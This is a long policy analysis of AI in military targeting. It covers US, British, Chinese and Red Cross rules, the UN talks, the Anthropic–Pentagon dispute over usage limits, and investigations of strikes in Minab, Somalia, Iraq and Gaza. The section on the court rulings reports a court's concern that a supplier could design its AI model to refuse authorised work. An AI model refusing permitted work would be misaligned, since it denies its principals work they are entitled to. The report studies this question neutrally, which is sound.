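Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires most of them to pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before forces receive them. Three senior officials must approve the weapon each time, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement if there is an urgent military need.

Before development, the reviewers check that the weapon can complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or request more input from an operator. The reviewers also check that the design accounts for risks to things other than the target. A large change to the algorithms or intended targets of an approved weapon requires a new review. If engineers modified an approved anti-tank weapon to attack ships, the old approval would probably not cover it.

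Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, which gives developers of anti-ship missiles a strong reason to want their weapons classified that way. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they attack only objects, not people. Exempt weapons must still meet the general rules on testing, human judgement and the law of war.

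CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to American policy but may be out of date.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing, brought weapons into service faster or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His letter is not evidence that the Pentagon had decided on any of these changes.

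Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing categories while keeping their basic structure. The case of ships A and B suggests that one useful update would be to state how reliably a missile must distinguish the selected target from similar ships before it counts as semi-autonomous.

### British, Chinese and Red Cross positions

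The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time, or that people set its operating limits in advance. The standard therefore does not require a person to approve each target either. A missile searching for ship A could meet the standard without a data link if the limits on its search were tight enough for the waters around the ship.

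China distinguished between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn and extend its functions beyond what people expect.

Under the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so China's ban would affect very few weapons. It would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but had a working stop command. China also said that acceptable weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than the American and British standards, because a missile that nobody can recall would not meet it. Many ordinary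 missiles are of this kind, and the paper does not explain how to apply the condition to them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed the most specific limits. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene. It suggested, for example, allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as warships. That limit would rule out attacks on a tanker that becomes a target because of its cargo.

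The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. A missile fired at a particular ship seems to fall outside this definition because the commander chose the ship. But the proposed limits on area and duration would still be useful for such a missile, since a smaller search area and a shorter flight reduce the chance of hitting a different ship.

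### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of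 2026.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Earlier in the week, Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

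The Red Cross regretted the result and urged states to act on a call that 163 of them had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. That number is larger than 100 partly because the October text, as the Red Cross described it, called for negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding. A vote in the General Assembly also does not require consensus.

Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal status. It is too early to say whether the final text would cover a missile that searches for a ship chosen by a commander. A definition based on selecting targets "without human intervention" would be open to the same argument as the American directive about when selection happens.

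### Which rules cover decision-support software

Most of these rules concern weapons, but image-matching software often only advises people. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. If the Maven Smart System proposes a ship as a target and an officer approves the strike, the directive may cover the missile but would not normally cover Maven.

The main rules apply as follows:

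| Rules | Weapon that selects its own target | Missile fired at a chosen ship | Decision-support software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Governs the attack | Governs the attack | Governs any attack that follows |
| Directive 3000.09 | Applies, usually with senior review | Applies, normally without senior review | Does not apply unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| British 2022 policy | Requires appropriate human involvement | Requires it if the missile identifies and selects the target | General principles for military AI apply |
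| Red Cross proposals on autonomous weapons | Ban or restrict it | Probably do not apply if the user chose the ship | Do not apply |
| UN weapons-convention talks | Cover it | Depends on the definition | Do not cover it |

Decision-support software is still subject to some controls. The Pentagon's AI principles make its staff responsible for the AI they use and require defined uses, testing and auditable methods. American targeting doctrine also requires a person to approve the strike. But neither requires such software to go through the two senior reviews that an autonomous weapon would normally need.

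CSIS argues for closing part of this gap by treating the software-driven process, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would match how targeting now works, because a false match in Maven could lead to as much harm as one in a missile. Deciding where the system ends is difficult, since weather forecasts and maps also influence attacks. A narrower rule could cover only software that names, ranks or matches possible targets.

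*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The provision is not law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest over the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Senate had not advanced it before Congress adjourned at the end of September.

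### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about whether a supplier may set limits that the government has not set for itself. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

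On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering a new policy that would require them to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the removal of its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

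Anthropic considers today's AI models too unreliable for autonomous weapons and believes mass surveillance within the United States violates people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. The Pentagon maintains that private companies should not restrict military operations and that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose.

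American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" could include a weapon that Anthropic's terms would forbid. The Pentagon can also revise Directive 3000.09 without an act of Congress, whereas a contract term would bind it until both sides agreed to a change.

Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability, since a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than a customer does. That argument would weaken if the models improved or if the Pentagon's tests showed a particular weapon to be safe. The Pentagon's case is stronger on who should make national policy, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. That does not oblige a company to sell its product for every use the government permits, or entitle the government to punish a company for refusing.

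The restriction would also leave much military use of Claude unaffected. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not obviously stop officers from using the model to summarise intelligence about a frigate before they approve an attack. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to supervised weapons. Some accounts describe it as covering "fully autonomous" weapons, a category that Directive 3000.09 does not define.

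Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California called one supply chain designation of Anthropic "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

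On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions. It held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, rejecting the idea that openly enforcing contract restrictions created this kind of risk.

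Under the rulings, a supplier may refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the September ruling allows the Pentagon to respond by excluding that supplier's products from defence work. The August ruling still blocks the other designation. Neither court decided whether Claude should control weapons.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

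## What investigations of recent strikes show

Investigators have to reconstruct how a strike came about to judge how much control people had over it. Journalists and Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, have tried to do this for several American strikes in which AI may have played a part. All of these strikes hit targets on land, but US forces use the same doctrine and some of the same software against ships.

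### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Military Times, and its building had once been inside the base. Satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and social media accounts.

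Sources disagree about how many people died in the Minab school strike. In March, Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. At the end of that month, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) put the toll at over 170. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. In October, Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

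The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, though it comes from an official of a government at war with the United States. The sources agree that most of the dead were children.

The US military had recorded the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, explains how the mistake persisted. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the database staff use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

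The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. Outdated data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, roughly three or more years after the wall went up. If both dates are right, the imagery should have shown the wall, so its age alone cannot explain the mistake. Avoiding the mistake also required someone to notice the wall and ask what it meant, as the analyst may have done.

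Vetting, the optional check on the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, which suggests that it is normal practice but doesn't show that it happened in this case. According to Albergotti, it is also unclear whether anyone asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images.

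### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN. The Pentagon has not published the results. Preliminary findings reported in early March attributed the strike to an American Tomahawk missile and "outdated" targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In June, President Trump said of the attack, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." He did not say what the mistake was. In October, DeCamp wrote that the administration had still not admitted carrying out the strike.

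Unnamed sources told Bloomberg in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth intended to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official speaking for the department said it was continuing. The Russian news site 72news.ru, drawing on The Atlantic, reported on 22 November in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) that the cause had still not been disclosed.

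The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The deadline would have no effect while the Pentagon described the investigation as unfinished, and the committee might not publish the report once it received it.

### Whether people or AI were at fault

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said the compound was probably on a target list that staff had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. By their account, analysts either missed public information about the school and the changes in the satellite images, or failed to enter what they knew in the database. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker quoted earlier, also blamed outdated data but had no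 inside knowledge of the strike.

Bloomberg's October story gives AI a larger role. It reports that Pentagon investigators found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. This account deserves more weight than Albergotti's because it is later and draws on the investigation itself. But the investigators' report has not been published, and the story does not specify which software staff relied on, or for what.

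Both accounts could be right. Software could have taken the outdated entry from the database and ranked it high on a list of targets, and officers could have assumed that someone had already checked it. In that case, people would have caused the original error, and their trust in the software would have helped it go unnoticed. Alternatively, staff might have chosen the school without AI and used software only for a later check. The public evidence does not distinguish between these possibilities.

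Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than current, human-led systems. That depends on which information it receives. Software that searched the internet might have found the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, but software that reads only the target database will repeat the database's mistakes.

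Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. This seems like an easy improvement. A flag would be a good reason to investigate a target, but it would not be enough to settle what the building was, because public maps contain errors and an enemy could label a barracks as a school.

Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. In February 2026, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited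 by Military Times. A lack of staff may have contributed to the Minab strike, but no public evidence shows that anyone in the lost posts would have checked the target.

US forces used Maven widely on the first day of the war, so the school's entry may well have passed through it, but what, if anything, the software did with the entry is still unknown. It may have proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only displayed a target that people had chosen years before. In a letter dated 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Democracy Now! reported later that month that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role.

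### A correct match to an outdated record

As with ships, image matching can confirm that a building is the one in a target database, but not that it still has the purpose recorded there. For example, an entry might contain a 2019 picture of a building labeled "naval facility". If the roof and outline look the same in a 2026 picture, the software correctly reports a match with a high score. The screen then shows "naval facility" beside the score. The software only copied that label from the entry, but an officer could easily take the high score as evidence that the label is still right.

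If errors in matching and errors in the record are independent, the chance that both the match and the recorded purpose are right is:

P(both right) = P(match right) × P(recorded purpose still right)

If the match is 95% likely to be right, the recorded purpose is 90% likely to be right, and the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 85.5%. Software that raised the first figure to 99.9% would raise this chance only to 89.9%, and even perfect matching could not raise it above 90%.

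The second probability falls as records age. If 1% of sites change purpose each year, about 7% will have changed after seven years and 18% after 20. A list of 1,000 sites not updated for seven years would give the wrong purpose for about 68 of them. Few of those sites would be schools, but their match scores would not distinguish them from the rest.

Comparing pictures over time can reveal a change, but only if the older picture predates it. At Minab, a picture from 2012 would not have shown the wall. A picture from 2019 would probably have looked much like one from 2026, and software comparing the two might have reported no change. Reviewers therefore need a series of pictures covering the site's history. They also need other evidence to interpret a change, since a new wall might enclose a school or another part of the base.

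There is no public evidence that anyone ran image-matching software on the school. The same problem can arise without such software if an officer recognises the building in a new picture and trusts the old label.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

While investigators of the Minab strike are trying to explain a single attack, Airwars compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) presents the study, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November. It uses Katrina Manson's reporting to date Maven's arrival to December 2017. US special forces began using the software at Baledogle Airbase, and developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

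Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. The figures cover strikes that sources attributed to US forces, including some that the military may not have confirmed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them from The Intercept's version:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
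| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that calculation, the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

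The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also less certain than the rise in total deaths. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). With numbers this small, that difference could arise by chance even if the risk per strike had not changed.

Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, describes a dramatic escalation in American activity from July 2017. The number of US troops in Somalia grew from a few dozen in April to more than 500 in November. Purkiss (2018), reporting for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in President Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven could not have had much effect in Somalia until that year was nearly over.

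The rules had changed too. In March 2017, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020), though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that US Africa Command could now attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas before, the person also had to pose a threat. The new rules also required less vetting by other agencies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, adds that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more extensively.

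The looser rules were therefore in force for about nine months of the period that Airwars treats as "before Maven". If they increased civilian deaths, they did so in both periods, which makes it even harder to isolate the software's effect.

Maven might still have increased deaths without making any single strike less accurate, because it was intended partly to find more targets and speed up attacks, which could have made more strikes possible. The software and the looser rules could also have reinforced each other, with the software finding more people to attack and the rules permitting more strikes.

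The Intercept's version says there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair response to claims that it did, but the data cannot rule those claims out, because more civilians might have died without the software. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

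The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but this claim did not address the figures.

Africa Command has long disputed how many civilians its strikes killed. In 2019 it routinely stated in press releases that it assessed no civilians had died, according to The Nation. It has acknowledged six civilian deaths during its operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing The Guardian. Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes, which makes the official figure hard to believe. If that figure were right, there would have been little civilian harm for Maven to cause or prevent.

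Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's reported role is clearer. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were going home in the vehicle. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

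The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone wrongly concluded that the people in it were a threat. Maven's output may have drawn attention to the vehicle but included nothing about who was inside. An investigator could find out only by seeing what the commander saw.

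### The "no way of knowing" case

The US military could not establish whether it had used AI in a strike in Iraq in February 2024. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports the group's investigation with The Independent. On the night of 2–3 February, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his brother, was standing a few metres away.

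In a review released in summer 2025, the Pentagon accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as al-Rawi and obtained a condolence letter that the Pentagon had sent to his brother in January 2025. The Pentagon did not explain in the letter how al-Rawi had died.

The evidence about AI comes from Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer. She told Bloomberg in February 2024 that the command had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", and that Maven had helped to identify targets in these strikes. She did not say whether the car was one of those targets.

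When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

Airwars says the two statements appear to contradict each other. Both could be true if the command's records do not show when staff used AI. But in that case the first statement is almost no evidence that staff did not use AI, because an investigator would find no sign of it whether or not they had. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

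Airwars interprets the second statement as an admission that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes used AI. But the spokesperson's quoted words refer only to this strike, and they do not prove that no record exists. Maven might have stored the information somewhere the spokesperson could not or did not search.

Airwars could establish that the strike killed a civilian the military had not intended to kill, but not whether Maven was involved or anyone had misidentified the car. Even a record that Maven had detected the car would not show that AI caused al-Rawi's death. The software might have correctly identified a vehicle the military had other reasons to attack, and staff might have failed to notice a man standing beside it, or the car might have been the wrong target.

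### Records a reviewer would need

A reviewer needs to know what the software produced, what people saw and what they then decided. These records would answer the main questions:

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Original images, with the sensor and time | Was the wall at Minab, or the man beside the car, visible? |
| Reference picture and database entry as they stood that day | Was the recorded purpose out of date, and who had last checked it? |
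| Software version and settings | Would the same software give the same result again? |
| Match score and threshold | Did the software only just accept the match? |
| Alternatives and warnings shown | Did the officer see other candidates or an analyst's doubts? |
| Items each reviewer opened, and for how long | Did anyone examine the evidence behind the recommendation? |
| Each approval, with the person's name, authority and the time | Who decided, and what exactly did they approve? |

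The reviewer needs the software and data as they were at the time of the strike, because both change. Developers may have retrained a model several times since then, so running today's version on the old picture would test different software. Staff will probably also correct a database entry after a fatal mistake, and the correction could erase the evidence of what the entry contained before.

A match score means little without the scores of the other candidates. Suppose the software accepts matches above 0.85 and gives its top candidate 0.86. That candidate is well ahead if the next one scored 0.40, but barely ahead if the next one scored 0.84. An officer whose screen showed only the top candidate could not tell the difference.

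The time an officer spends reviewing a target is useful to know but easy to misread. An officer who approves a target after eight seconds may have already discussed it for an hour, and one who keeps it on screen for ten minutes may have been on the telephone. A record of which images and notes the officer opened would help distinguish these cases, though it could not show how carefully the officer examined them.

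Armed forces would need to keep these records for all strikes, including those with no reported harm. Otherwise researchers could not compare harm in strikes that used AI with harm in strikes that did not. Records of rejected targets would also show how often people disagreed with the software.

Secrecy justifies restricting who may read such records, but not doing without them. Software could create most of them automatically. NGA has taken a small step by creating a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, according to Airwars. The label would help investigators only if staff copied it into each strike's file, and it would not show what an officer saw or considered.

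Someone must also have a duty to examine the records. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that when a strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. But Congress already requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties. In the report that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress could require the same report to state whether AI helped select the target in each incident, but commands would have to record this at the time of the strike.

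## Whether human approval still amounts to judgement

Without records of what reviewers saw and did, outsiders cannot check how carefully people considered a particular strike. The dispute over human approval therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as the pace of attacks and experiments on how people treat advice from machines.

### The critics' argument

Most critics accept that a person approves each American strike, but they doubt that the approval always involves a judgement. Harding, in *AI at war in Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who worries that targeting "could end up just being a mere formality". The argument runs as follows:

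1. An approval is a judgement only if the reviewer has enough time, information that does not come from the machine, and real power to refuse.
2. AI-assisted campaigns leave less time for each target.
3. Reviewers tend to defer to machines.
4. Approval may therefore become a formality.

Witnesses at a House of Representatives hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from rights groups, policy institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

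Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance argued that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. If systems produce results faster than an operator can assess them, approval can become a formality, especially when one person works with several systems at once. This account comes from the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news agency with an obvious interest in criticising American targeting, but it is consistent with Oliverio's report.

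The first premise is too strict, because experts can judge quickly. A naval officer may recognise a hospital ship at a glance, and that is still a judgement. The person who approves a strike may also be only the last of several people who considered it. A more defensible premise is that somebody involved must have had the time, information and power to stop the strike.

An officer may recognise a tanker in a second, but needs longer to weigh the lives of its crew against the military advantage of sinking it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

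### The pace of strikes in Iran

The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from the war with Iran. On 2 March 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to US military units.

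US Central Command (CENTCOM) kept a running total. Israel National News and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) relayed two of its early figures, and later ones appear in successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The third column below is calculated from these rounded totals, so it is only approximate:

| Time since the war began | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
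|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Department of War |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 320 | Israel National News |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | 510 | Kurdistan24 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

Other published figures fit this series, and they differ because each is a cumulative count on a different date. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives 3,000 targets for roughly the first week. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports more than 5,500 by 11 March, and Kurdistan24 reports more than 12,300 after a month. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days.

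These figures cover American attacks only. Caine said that Israel had separately struck hundreds of targets. The figures count targets rather than sites or explosions, and a target can be a single radar, a missile launcher or a whole command post, according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*. One air base could therefore contain many targets.

The figures for weapons are harder to reconcile. Caine spoke of "tens of thousands of pieces" of ordnance after 57 hours, but CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later reported more than 2,000 munitions in just under 100 hours, so the two men cannot have been counting the same things.

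### How much time the pace left for review

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 1.44 minutes. Over the first 38 days, the average was about 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. These intervals equal the time spent on each review only if one person reviewed every target, one after another, while the attacks were going on.

The time available depends on how many people do the reviewing and how many targets they still have to review:

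minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works / targets needing fresh review

Official accounts of the campaign do not give the number of reviewers, so the numbers in this table are invented:

| Reviewers | Targets needing fresh review | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person for 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.44 |
| 50 people for 12 hours each | 1,000 | 36 |
| 50 people for 12 hours each | 200 | 180 |
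| 5 people for 12 hours each | 200 | 18 |

If two people had to examine every target separately, the times would halve. One commander who had to approve all 1,000 targets individually would still have only 1.44 minutes for each, however many people had worked on them earlier.

Planners had prepared many of the early targets in advance. Caine described "months, and in some cases, years" of planning and said that US forces had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets". If planners had prepared 1,000 targets over 100 days, they would have needed to review only ten a day. Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times the number of targets US forces could process before Maven. That comparison is misleading if the pre-Maven figure covers one day's processing and planners had spent months preparing the first day's strikes.

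Later strikes may therefore be more worrying than those of the first day. As the war went on, the forces presumably used up the prepared targets and relied more on new ones. Klare reports that Maven could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. The pace had fallen to a few hundred a day by then, but reviewers may have had less time to examine the targets before the strikes.

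Early vetting also loses its value if nobody repeats it, as the outdated record for the school in Minab showed.

The ratio of people to targets gives critics better evidence. In the exercises described earlier, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. If the smaller group handled the same number of targets, each person was responsible for about 100 times as many. The software may have done most of the work that the other 1,980 or so people used to do, but some of them would also have noticed mistakes, and the published comparison does not show how many mistakes they noticed.

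### The 20-second checks in Gaza

The best-known claim about very short reviews concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

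At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. But what reviewers checked was a worse problem than how quickly they did it. The officers said an examination of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would have removed almost none of the men among them, even if the reviewer had spent an hour on each name.

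The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of what reviewers did as well as their description of the software. The officers spoke anonymously but claimed direct experience, and the military has not published records that would show which account is correct.

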